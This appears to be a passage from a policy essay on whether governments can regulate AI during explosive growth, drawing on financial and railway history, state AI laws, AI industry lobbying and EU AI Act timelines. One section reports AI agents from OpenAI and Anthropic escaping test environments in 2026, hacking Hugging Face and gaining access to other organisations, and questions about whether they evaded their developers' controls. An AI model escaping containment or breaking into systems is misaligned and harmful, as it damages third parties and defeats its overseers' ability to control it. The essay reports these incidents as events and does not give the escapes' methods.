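Elections may also encourage the cycle. *Regulatory Cycles* (Almasi, Dagher and Prato, 2022) presents a model in which competent politicians take risks with regulation to show voters that they are competent. Politicians look skilful when they loosen a rule and the economy grows, but they get little credit for keeping a rule that prevents a crash, because voters never see the crash.

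### How rules wear down

Laws passed after a crash often weaken once people stop paying attention. Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, calls this the "regulatory sine curve". Investors are numerous and badly organised, so the finance industry usually gets its way. A crisis makes it worthwhile for an ambitious politician to organise the investors and pass a law. When the crisis fades, the industry regains its advantage. Regulators then write vague rules and enforce them half-heartedly, and legislators eventually repeal parts of the law.

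Coffee, a law professor, traces this cycle in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened company accounting in 2002, and in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which overhauled bank regulation after the financial crisis. He calls the risk of the whole financial system failing a "political orphan". Even investors' usual allies may oppose limits on it, because less risk can mean less lending and fewer jobs. Limits on the most serious AI risks could also lack political support, because workers and shareholders might fear losing the benefits of the boom.

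Coffee (2018) reported that American policy had moved almost entirely toward deregulation for the previous six years, and the government had begun to roll back the Dodd-Frank Act's stress tests, which check whether a bank could survive a severe recession. ProMarket's *Regulatory Cycles* describes deregulation speeding up while the stock market broke records. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically faced the strictest rules from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve's own review partly blamed weaker supervision.

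The legal scholar Roberta Romano holds nearly the opposite view. In *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, she argues that legislators in a crisis adopt whatever proposals are available, which often fit the problem badly. The American system of checks and balances then makes these laws hard to repeal, so costly mistakes accumulate. Coffee replies that industry usually gets the flaws fixed quickly.

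Romano and Coffee could both be right. The Dodd-Frank Act is still law, as Romano would expect, but parts of it are much weaker than they were in 2010, as Coffee would expect. Either problem would be worse for AI regulation during explosive growth. A badly designed law would become outdated faster, and a good law that weakened over eight years would do so while the industry grew about eightfold.

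### The railways before 1887

Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act in 1887, decades into the expansion of the railways and without a crash to prompt it. The act created the first federal regulatory agency in the United States, the Interstate Commerce Commission. The first American railways had opened around 1830, and the network had grown from about 30,000 miles in 1860 to about 150,000 by 1887. Railway companies laid more track that year than in any other.

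Farmers and merchants had complained for years that railways gave secret discounts to large customers and charged more for short journeys on routes without competition than for longer journeys on routes with it. Illinois and several other states passed laws to control rates in the 1870s. In 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not regulate journeys that crossed their borders. This left most railway traffic with no regulator, and within four months Congress passed a law to regulate it.

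In Kingdon's terms, farmers had long made the problem known, and the states and earlier bills in Congress had supplied proposals. The court then created the opportunity. Some historians think many railway companies also wanted a federal law because it might end ruinous price wars.

The act required rates to be "reasonable and just" and banned the secret discounts, but didn't clearly say whether the commission could set a rate itself. In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that it could not. The railways won 15 of the 16 cases involving the commission that reached the court by 1905, and Congress did not give the commission firm power to set maximum rates until 1906.

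Congress took nearly sixty years to create a railroad regulator and another nineteen to give it the power to set prices. The delay was tolerable because the rail network grew by only about 6% a year between 1860 and 1887. At 30% a year, that 27-year expansion would have taken about six years, and the industry would have become nearly 150 times as large in the nineteen years before the regulator could set prices.

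### AI laws passed during the boom

The states have again acted before Congress. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law regulating companies that develop the most advanced AI models. The California and New York laws place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| Law | Main requirements | How it changed |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026 | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers | Legislators dropped a requirement for outside audits. The governor had vetoed a much stricter bill in 2024 |
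| New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and in force from January 2027 | Publish a safety plan and report critical incidents within 72 hours | The governor secured a cut in the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and the removal of a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026 and in force from January 2027 | Similar to the other two, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 | Legislators included the kind of audit that California had dropped |

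The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the dates and fines for New York. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois audits as the first that any state has required of these companies.

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to hire outside auditors and to be able to shut a model down completely. It would also have let the state's attorney general sue over serious harm. After vetoing the bill, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. They recommended making companies more open about their safety practices, and SB 53 largely followed that approach. As Kingdon would expect, a proposal was ready when the politics improved.

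These laws are evidence that governments can regulate an industry without waiting for a disaster. But the provisions that passed were mostly acceptable to companies. Leading developers had already published their own safety plans before California required them, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53. The provisions that could have stopped a release or exposed a company to large penalties were dropped. This fits Coffee's view that organised industries usually prevail when nothing has gone badly wrong.

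Illinois offers some reason for optimism because its law went further than the one it resembles. A weak first law can make a stronger one easier to pass, because other states can copy its text and see that the industry survived it. Abiad and Mody noticed a similar pattern in finance, where countries that had made a small reform became much more likely to make another. But the state laws may not last, because federal politicians have tried to override them.

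### What followed the 2026 disclosures

OpenAI agents that had escaped from a cybersecurity test hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 through a previously unknown software flaw, according to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). The same month, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had also escaped during testing and gained access to three other organisations. The incidents did far less damage than a disaster would, but they gave the public a clear example of a danger that had seemed hypothetical to many people.

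American officials responded mainly by asking questions. Rozen (2026) reported in *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* that 29 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and 22 wrote to Anthropic in August. They asked how OpenAI monitored its agents and whether the agents had evaded its controls, and they called for hearings.

A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman declined to appear. The Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, suggested making developers liable for the damage their systems cause, saying "if you break it, you pay for it." But senators disagreed about whether slowing AI down would give China the lead.

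Existing law may not settle who is responsible when an AI agent hacks a computer. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a debate over whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, could apply to AI companies. The act punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and intent is hard to prove if nobody told the agent to do it. An advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, has sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, seeking a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI says the case has no merit.

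California's new AI law was in force at the time of the Hugging Face hack, but it may not have required anyone to report it. Under the law, a loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. Another clause covers models that deceive their developers, but exempts some kinds of tests. Legislators who write rules before an accident have to guess what it will look like, and they may guess wrong.

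The European Union could do more because it already had a law. Its AI Office, which had gained its enforcement powers in August, found the documents volunteered by the two companies insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the cases as the first test of the rules. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that the European Commission was assessing the replies in early December. The Commission could open formal investigations that month, though Faisal reports that the decision may slip to January. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

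Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies to the agents' escape, as Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The act exempts some research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. If the companies win that argument, the EU will have learned of a gap in its law from an incident that did limited harm, and could still close it.

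The United States could also use the incidents to prepare. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, a Brennan Center for Justice paper, Toh (2026) urges the government to look for systemic failures to inform regulation. Even if Congress passed nothing now, an investigation could produce the kind of ready proposal that Kefauver had in 1962.

### If the first serious accident comes too late

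A long period without an accident can make people less willing to regulate, even if the danger is real. Aizenman explains why in *Financial Crisis and the Paradox of Under and Overregulation*, using a model in which people revise their estimate of the danger each year. Suppose voters think AI is equally likely to be safe or to have a 10% chance of causing a disaster each year. After ten years without a disaster, they should put the chance that it is dangerous at only about 26%. If the industry had grown by 30% a year over that time, it would be nearly 14 times as large, and a disaster could do much more harm.

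Finance has gone through many cycles because countries recover from crashes and rewrite their rules. They might not be able to do the same after an AI accident. If a system copied itself onto thousands of computers, or helped someone release a deadly virus, a new law could not undo the harm. A government that waited for proof of this kind of danger would get it only when the catastrophe happened.

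Dependence on AI could also make an accident hard to correct. In 2008 governments rescued banks that had behaved recklessly, because letting them fail would have hurt everyone else. If hospitals, power grids and tax offices ran on a few AI models, officials might hesitate to switch off a faulty one. Abiad and Mody note that governments in banking crises often offered strong banks temporary monopoly power in exchange for taking over weak ones. After an AI accident, a government might similarly leave more of the economy dependent on whichever company looked safest.

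The type of crisis matters too. If AI shares crashed because investors had paid too much for them, angry voters would probably demand protection for investors and pensions. Such a law might do nothing about dangerous models. An accident during a boom would focus attention on the dangers of AI, but the industry would keep growing while legislators worked. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank financial reform act 22 months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. An industry growing by 30% a year would expand by about 60% in that time.

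Governments can depend less on disasters by learning from near misses, as aviation does. In December 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The government then set up a system that lets pilots report such incidents confidentially and shares the lessons with every airline. NASA has run it since 1976. An equivalent for AI would need to include near misses, most of which California's law leaves out.

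## Would AI companies turn their gains into political influence?

Explosive growth would probably give AI companies more political influence, though they might not get much of it by spending on elections. In 2026, groups funded by AI companies and investors spent $79 million on congressional races, and most of the candidates they backed in close contests lost. Companies have more influence over technical rules that few voters follow, especially when officials rely on them for advice. They would be most powerful if the economy depended on their investment, because strict regulation might then cause a recession.

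### How an industry captures its regulator

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually get the regulation they want. Politicians need votes and money, and an industry can offer both in return for subsidies, fixed prices or limits on new competitors. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new major airline start since it was created in 1938.

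In Stigler's theory, influence over regulation depends on who has enough at stake to get involved. Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI companies $1 billion a year and be worth $10 a year to each of 340 million Americans. The public would gain $3.4 billion a year, more than three times what the companies would lose. But each company would have a good reason to hire lobbyists, because it would lose $200 million a year, while few people would spend time defending a $10 benefit.

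In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss say that anyone alleging capture should explain what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it toward what the industry wanted, and show that the industry deliberately caused the shift. Critics now apply a looser test, alleging capture whenever a company seems happy with a rule. Carpenter and Moss also ask how bad the capture is. Sometimes the public would be better off with no regulation, but more often a regulator under industry influence is still worth having.

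New York's RAISE Act shows how hard it is to meet this standard. Technology companies had opposed the bill, and the changes the governor secured before signing it favoured them. But the governor may have wanted a law closer to California's for other reasons, so the case for capture is incomplete.

Stigler's own examples, in which established firms use regulation to keep out new ones, don't fit the state AI laws well. The California and New York laws apply mainly to large companies, so they do little to keep small ones out.

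### Lobbying in earlier booms

During Britain's railway mania of the 1840s, many legislators invested in the industry they were supposed to oversee. Every new line needed an act of Parliament, and an official list of large railway investors in 1845 included 157 of the 658 members of the House of Commons. Parliamentary rules barred members from voting directly for their own interests, but a member could support a colleague's railway and expect support for his own in return.

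Rui Esteves and Gabriel Geisler Mesevage estimated in *Private Benefits, Public Vices* (2021) that vote trading of this kind accounted for about a quarter of the railway bills that Parliament approved. They inferred the deals from patterns in the decisions, because members had little reason to record their deals. Legislators who own AI shares would have a similar conflict of interest during an AI boom, and faster growth would make it larger.

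*A Fistful of Dollars* (2009), by Deniz Igan, Prachi Mishra and Thierry Tressel, compares lenders that lobbied on mortgage issues during the American housing boom of the 2000s with lenders that did not. Between 2000 and 2006, the lenders that lobbied made larger mortgage loans relative to borrowers' incomes. When the crash came, more borrowers fell behind on their payments in areas where those lenders had expanded fastest.

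In related work on financial bills from about the same period, Igan and Mishra found that 5% of bills that would have tightened the rules became law, compared with 16% of those that would have loosened them. Most bills fail, so the difference between the two rates matters more than how low they are. It is unclear whether lobbying led lenders to take more risks, because lenders that already planned to take risks had the most to gain from lobbying.

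Atif Mian, Amir Sufi and Francesco Trebbi found in *The Political Economy of the Subprime Mortgage Credit Expansion* (2013) that from 2002 the mortgage industry gave a growing share of its donations to members of Congress whose districts had many subprime borrowers, people with poor credit records. Over the next five years, both the donations and the number of these borrowers became better predictors of how a member voted on housing. The lenders' money therefore supported something many voters already wanted. AI companies can't count on similar support from voters while most of them want more regulation.

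Lobbying can be extremely profitable when the subject is obscure. In 2004 Congress let companies bring overseas profits home at a very low tax rate for a limited time. Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz calculated in 2009 that companies saved about $220 in tax for each dollar they had spent lobbying for the measure. They studied a successful campaign, so the average return on lobbying is surely much lower.

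### AI money in the 2026 elections

OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to about $3 million over the same period. Meta spent about $26 million in 2025, though it lobbies on many subjects besides AI.

Spending on elections was much larger. AI super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates, spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The industry could afford far more. Alphabet's capital spending alone came to $79 million every eight hours in 2025. If AI companies' election spending grew by 30% a year, it would reach about $1.1 billion in ten years.

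Much of the money came from two rival networks. One, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national standard in place of state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million. The other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic has also given millions of dollars to a related nonprofit, on the condition that it not spend the money on elections.

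The networks' biggest fight was over a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, notes that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The result is therefore weak evidence that voters opposed regulation.

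The networks' candidates had mixed results in close races in November, and Leading the Future did worse. The figures below come from Sataua and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | Who spent the money | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a group that supports data centres, for Darline Graham (Republican) | $4.8 million | Lost |
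| Montana, 1st district | Leading the Future, for Aaron Flint (Republican) | $590,000 | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future, for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary | $509,000 | Lost in November |
| Florida, 25th district | Leading the Future, for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $260,000 | Won |
| Florida, 25th district | Public First, for Moskowitz's opponent, Scott Singer (Republican) | $857,000 | Lost |
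| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First, for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | $960,000 | Lost in November |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First, against Gabe Evans (Republican) | $600,000 | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | $270,000 | Won |

### Did the money win, or did it follow the winners?

A super PAC can make itself look powerful by backing candidates who would win anyway. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC and a model for the AI groups, boasted that it had backed the winner in 92% of its races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake won all 74 races where it backed the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

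The AI groups also avoided risk in the general election. Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on likely winners in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank.

The networks took more risks in the primaries, putting most of their $50.7 million into races whose outcome was in doubt, but their results were no better. Both networks spent heavily on Bores's race and gained little. The AI and cryptocurrency industries also spent nearly $20 million on the Illinois primaries in March and mostly lost, according to *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries* (Brown, 2026).

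The November results probably make the money look less effective than it was, because the whole country moved toward the Democrats. They won both chambers of Congress and took at least seven Senate seats from the Republicans, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). Shortly before the vote, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) calculated that groups that promote AI had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats. Some of those Republicans would have lost no matter how much was spent.

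Older research also suggests that extra campaign money has little effect. In a 1994 study, the economist Steven Levitt compared US House races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once, so that he could separate the effect of money from the candidates' own appeal. He found that an extra $100,000 of spending changed a candidate's share of the vote by at most about a third of a percentage point.

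AI money may even have hurt the candidates who received it. In South Carolina, Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and beat her by more than four points. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that a critic of Leading the Future argued the attacks on Bores in New York had created a backlash that brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

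However, the donors may have wanted to frighten legislators as much as to win seats. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, writes that one aim of the spending was to punish lawmakers who push for state AI rules. An attack on one legislator might make many others more cautious. Wilkins, in *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists*, quotes a prediction that many candidates would find it "easier to say nothing" about AI. This effect is hard to measure because nobody records the bills that legislators decide not to introduce.

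State legislators don't seem very frightened so far. Illinois's governor signed the strictest of the three state laws in July, weeks after Bores lost. In Utah, the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican, to drop a bill that would have made AI companies more open about their models. He refused for months and still won his race for the state senate, Axios reported.

### The fight over state AI laws

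Leading the Future's main goal is a federal law that would override, or "preempt", state AI laws. Congress had not passed one by December 2026, despite several attempts.

In May 2025 the House approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a large budget bill. Forty state attorneys general and seventeen Republican governors objected, and the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Republicans tried again that November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, but that attempt also failed.

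President Trump then tried to block state AI regulation without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order telling his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold federal funds from them, according to Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026). An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the threat of losing federal funds might discourage a state from passing one. Six months later states were increasingly regulating AI anyway, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

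In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a compromise. Their draft would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, the leading AI companies would face an audit twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that unions, consumer groups and House Democrats quickly opposed it.

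Preemption isn't always a sign of capture. The Obernolte-Trahan draft would have replaced several weak reporting laws with federal audits, which might have improved oversight. The 2025 proposal offered nothing in return for a ten-year ban, so it was much closer to what Carpenter and Moss would call capture.

The midterms made it harder for Congress to preempt state AI laws, but they didn't make strict federal rules likely. The new Congress is keener on regulation, but any bill will need the signature of a president who prefers light regulation (Londono, 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*). If neither side can pass a federal law, the state laws stay in force. In most industries, deadlock in Washington protects companies from regulation, but here it also stops them from getting rid of state laws. A country without strong state governments would not have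 such laws to fall back on.

### Who understands the technology?

An industry that understands its technology better than lawmakers do can influence the rules without spending money on elections. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* argues that lawmakers who lack expertise turn to the companies they mean to regulate, and end up with rules that protect those companies from competitors. Congress made this more likely in 1995, when it closed the Office of Technology Assessment, its own source of technical advice.

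The European Union's AI Act has a similar problem, because it states its requirements in general terms and leaves much of the technical detail to private standards bodies. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found in 2025 that just over half the members of the main standards committee came from companies or consultancies. Companies have good reason to take part, since they know which tests are practical, but a vague standard might let a company meet the law without making its model any safer.

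Some of what lobbyists sell as expertise is really access. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found that when a senator left office, the revenue of a lobbyist who had once worked for that senator fell by 24%. The lobbyist knew as much about policy as before, so clients must have been paying partly for the connection.

Companies could gain more influence this way during explosive growth than they do now. The technology would change faster, so officials' knowledge would go out of date sooner, and higher industry pay would draw more experts out of government. Legislators can get advice elsewhere, as California did before it passed SB 53, but independent experts often can't examine unreleased models unless the companies agree.

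### When the economy depends on AI investment

Charles Lindblom, a political scientist, argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that governments defer to business even when no one lobbies them. Companies decide how much to invest and how many people to employ. A government can forbid them to do something harmful, but it can't easily order them to build a factory, so it has to persuade them. If they invest less, unemployment rises and voters blame the government. Political scientists call this structural power, and companies can have it without coordinating, since each may decide separately that a project no longer looks profitable.

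Growth concentrated in AI would increase this power quickly. Suppose AI makes up 5% of an economy and grows by 30% a year while everything else grows by 3%. AI would account for about a third of the economy's growth in the first year. After ten years, it would make up 35% of the economy and account for about 84% of its growth. A finance minister would then find it very hard to support a rule that might stop AI investment.

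American officials have already used this argument. In November 2025 Trump called for a single federal standard for AI. He said AI investment was helping to make the American economy the "hottest" in the world and that overregulation by the states threatened it. A few days later David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, cited a newspaper's estimate that AI investment accounted for half of GDP growth. He said a reversal would risk a recession and that "we can't afford to go backwards".

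Governor Newsom used a milder version when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. His veto message mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, though his main stated objection was that the bill covered only the largest models.

These statements don't prove that growth was the real reason for the decisions. Trump also cited competition with China, and he opposes many kinds of regulation. The estimate Sacks quoted was misleading because much of the money is spent on imported equipment, which Furman's much smaller figure accounts for. But politicians act on what they believe, so even an exaggerated figure can give companies structural power.

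A fall in share prices can make the warning more vivid. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the midterms. Investors seem to have expected stricter oversight from a Democratic Congress, though share prices fall for many reasons. Even without a threat from any company, legislators who take office in January will know that many voters' retirement savings depend on these shares.

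Explosive growth would also weaken companies' structural power in one respect. Suppose a planned data centre would earn 40% a year, or 36% under a safety rule. If other investments earn 10%, the owner will still build it, so a threat not to invest is hard to believe. But if the owner could earn 40% in another country without the rule, it may build there instead. Companies' strongest threat would therefore be to move abroad, and governments could weaken that threat by agreeing on common rules.

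How well this threat works depends on how much a company needs the market it threatens to leave. In 2008 American officials pushed the country's largest banks, including some that didn't want the money, to accept public funds with conditions attached. The British bank HSBC successfully refused a similar rescue. Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke argued in 2014 that HSBC could refuse because it earned most of its profits outside Britain, whereas the American banks couldn't do without the American market. By the same reasoning, the United States and the European Union could be firmer with AI companies than a small country could.

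Lindblom's argument also assumes that voters will miss the investment if it goes. Semafor's *The year tech started losing* reports that more voters feel that they are losing out and that the industries driving growth have made their lives worse. In November, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. If most of the gains from explosive growth went to people who own capital, many voters might not punish a government for slowing that growth.

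### Carvalho's scenario

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), by the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho, combines money, expertise and structural power in a single scenario. Carvalho calls it a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome. He expects it to develop through many short-sighted decisions rather than a conspiracy.

Carvalho gives two reasons why governments won't slow AI down. Western governments are competing with China, and they need growth to pay for pensions and health care. He cites a Treasury estimate that the American government has promised $79.5 trillion more over 75 years than it has the revenue to pay for. Governments therefore remove obstacles for AI companies, help to finance them and protect the leaders from competition. The companies use these advantages to take over other industries. Eventually they become so important that they can force a government to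 give in by cutting off its access to AI.

| Step | Shown or only argued? |
|---|---|
| Governments decide they can't afford to slow AI | Partly shown. Trump revoked President Biden's AI safety order on his first day back in office, but American states and the EU have passed AI laws |
| They free AI companies from ordinary rules on land, energy and data | Partly shown. The federal government made it easier to get permits for data centres in 2025, but hundreds of counties and towns have restricted them |
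| The government and the leading companies become partners | Partly shown. The White House hosted the launch of Stargate, a private data centre venture worth $500 billion, and the government owns part of Intel |
| A few AI companies absorb much of the economy, including energy and logistics | Argued |
| They put pressure on governments and rival firms by denying them AI | Argued |
| Elites no longer need other people's work and dismantle democratic institutions | Argued |

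Only the less alarming steps have some evidence behind them, and they have happened in other industries without leading to the rest. Governments have supported arms makers and airlines for decades, and those companies did not take over the economy. Carvalho responds that AI can do many kinds of mental work and can be sold all over the world, so its makers could expand into far more industries. That is plausible, but it depends on how the technology develops.

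Much of the scenario also depends on what Carvalho calls an "AI moat", which stops other companies from building comparable models cheaply. Some parts of the industry are already concentrated. Frey (2025) reports in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI’s Promise* that Nvidia made about 92% of the specialised chips used for training AI. But Carvalho accepts that DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model, made a lasting moat for the leading developers less likely. In his account, democratic institutions could be lost even without a moat, because cheap AI could also replace workers.

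In Carvalho's scenario, AI never produces the expected boom, and GDP could even shrink as people lose their incomes. A real boom would weaken one of his reasons for expecting governments to give in, because revenue would rise and old debts would shrink relative to the economy. A government that no longer needed faster growth could accept slightly slower growth in return for safety. But it would still be competing with China and would have a lot to lose if the boom ended.

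### What limits the companies' influence?

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Culpepper examined how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands made rules on corporate takeovers. Managers usually got the rules they wanted because the subject was technical and few voters cared about it. Politicians left it to the experts, most of whom worked for companies. When the public starts to pay attention, politicians have more to gain from opposing business, and lobbying becomes less effective.

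This fits the American record well. The industry mostly lost on data centres and the override of state laws, which both attracted a great deal of attention. The 2025 expensing rules attracted very little, and the fall in Microsoft's tax bill that followed was almost 150 times as large as all AI super PAC spending in 2026. Many other industries wanted those rules too, so they aren't evidence of the AI industry's power in particular, but they show how much money can depend on a law that few voters know much about.

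Public attention might limit AI companies' political influence less during explosive growth. Voters can follow an argument about one data centre or one bill. But if AI ran much of the economy, governments would make thousands of decisions about it each year, on matters such as testing standards, liability and what counts as an incident, and most would get no public attention.

Divisions within the industry also limit its influence. In Florida's 25th district, the two AI networks backed opposing candidates, and Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 while other technology companies resisted it. When companies disagree, legislators can get expert advice from both sides and have less reason to believe that a rule would ruin the industry. Sacks has accused Anthropic of encouraging fear of AI to capture its regulators. A company can sincerely want a rule that also hurts its rivals, which is one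 reason Carpenter and Moss insist on evidence of intent.

The divisions may not last. Both networks get much of their money from people who profit when AI grows, so they might unite against a rule that threatened that growth. If one company bought its competitors or pulled far ahead of them, legislators would have no rival experts to consult.

Other industries have been useful opponents too. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee helped defeat the proposed 2025 ban on state AI laws, partly because the ban threatened a Tennessee law that protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Publishers, film studios and authors have also fought AI companies over copyright, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle one lawsuit.

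These opponents would not disappear quickly. In the example where AI grows by 30% a year and everything else by 3%, the rest of the economy still produces about 65% of output after ten years. But by then most businesses in it would probably be using AI. A film studio that relied on AI to make its films might still want to be paid for its old ones, but it would be less likely to support a rule that made AI more expensive.

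## Can law and administration keep pace with very fast growth?

Even a government willing to stand up to AI companies may act too late. Passing and enforcing a new law usually takes years, and under explosive growth the industry could change completely in that time. Officials can move much faster when they already have the power. In June 2026 the American government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models within hours, but it had published no standard that the models had failed to meet.

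The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, in August 2026. Over that time, an economy growing by 3% a year would expand by 17%. At 30% a year, it would quadruple. For the faster-growing economy to expand by only 17% during the process, the EU would have had to finish in about seven months.

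If an unregulated industry does harm in proportion to its size, one growing by 30% a year would do about twice as much total harm during the wait as one growing by 3%. It would not do four times as much, because it reaches its full size only at the end. But more than half of the faster-growing industry's harm would come in the last two years, when a law drafted for the industry of 2021 would also fit it worst.

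### Where the time goes

A government has to notice a problem, pass a law, hire people and enforce the law. The EU was slow to notice general-purpose models. OpenAI released GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, ten months before the Commission proposed the AI Act, yet the proposal had no specific rules for such models. Legislators added them during negotiations in 2022 and 2023.

| Stage | End of stage | Length | Size of an economy growing by 30% a year (April 2021 = 100) |
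|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the law | August 2024 | 3.3 years | 236 |
| Giving companies time to prepare | August 2025 | 1 year | 307 |
| Companies have duties, but the Commission can't enforce them | August 2026 | 1 year | 400 |
| Investigating a company and fining it | August 2028, if it takes two years | 2 years | 675 |

The last row is a guess based on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission began investigating X under that law in December 2023 and fined the company two years later.

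The table has no row for hiring because the EU hired staff alongside the other stages. The AI Office began work in early 2024, before the act took effect, though its evaluation unit was still very small when the office's powers began. A government that expected explosive growth could hire most of its experts while the bill was still in the legislature.

The EU AI Act had some effect before anyone could enforce it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed a code of practice, which guided their compliance. The European Commission says its AI Office spent the year before enforcement began collecting information from companies and discussing how they reduce serious risks. But *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) explains that the Commission could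 not yet investigate or fine a company that refused to cooperate.

Other parts of the act will take longer still. The EU had planned to start regulating "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, in August 2026. On 24 July it published a law postponing these rules, according to the law firm Cooley. They now begin in December 2027 for most such uses and in August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the technical standards companies were meant to have before the rules began weren't ready. An economy that had grown by 30% a year since the Commission proposed the act would be nearly seven times as large by August 2028.

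The EU can amend a law much faster than it can write a new one. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X over its chatbot Grok, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission acted under the Digital Services Act, and that a ban on AI systems that make such images without consent would apply from 2 December. That is about eleven months after the investigation opened. This is probably close to the EU's best speed, because a bill amending the AI Act was already under discussion and few people wanted to defend the images.

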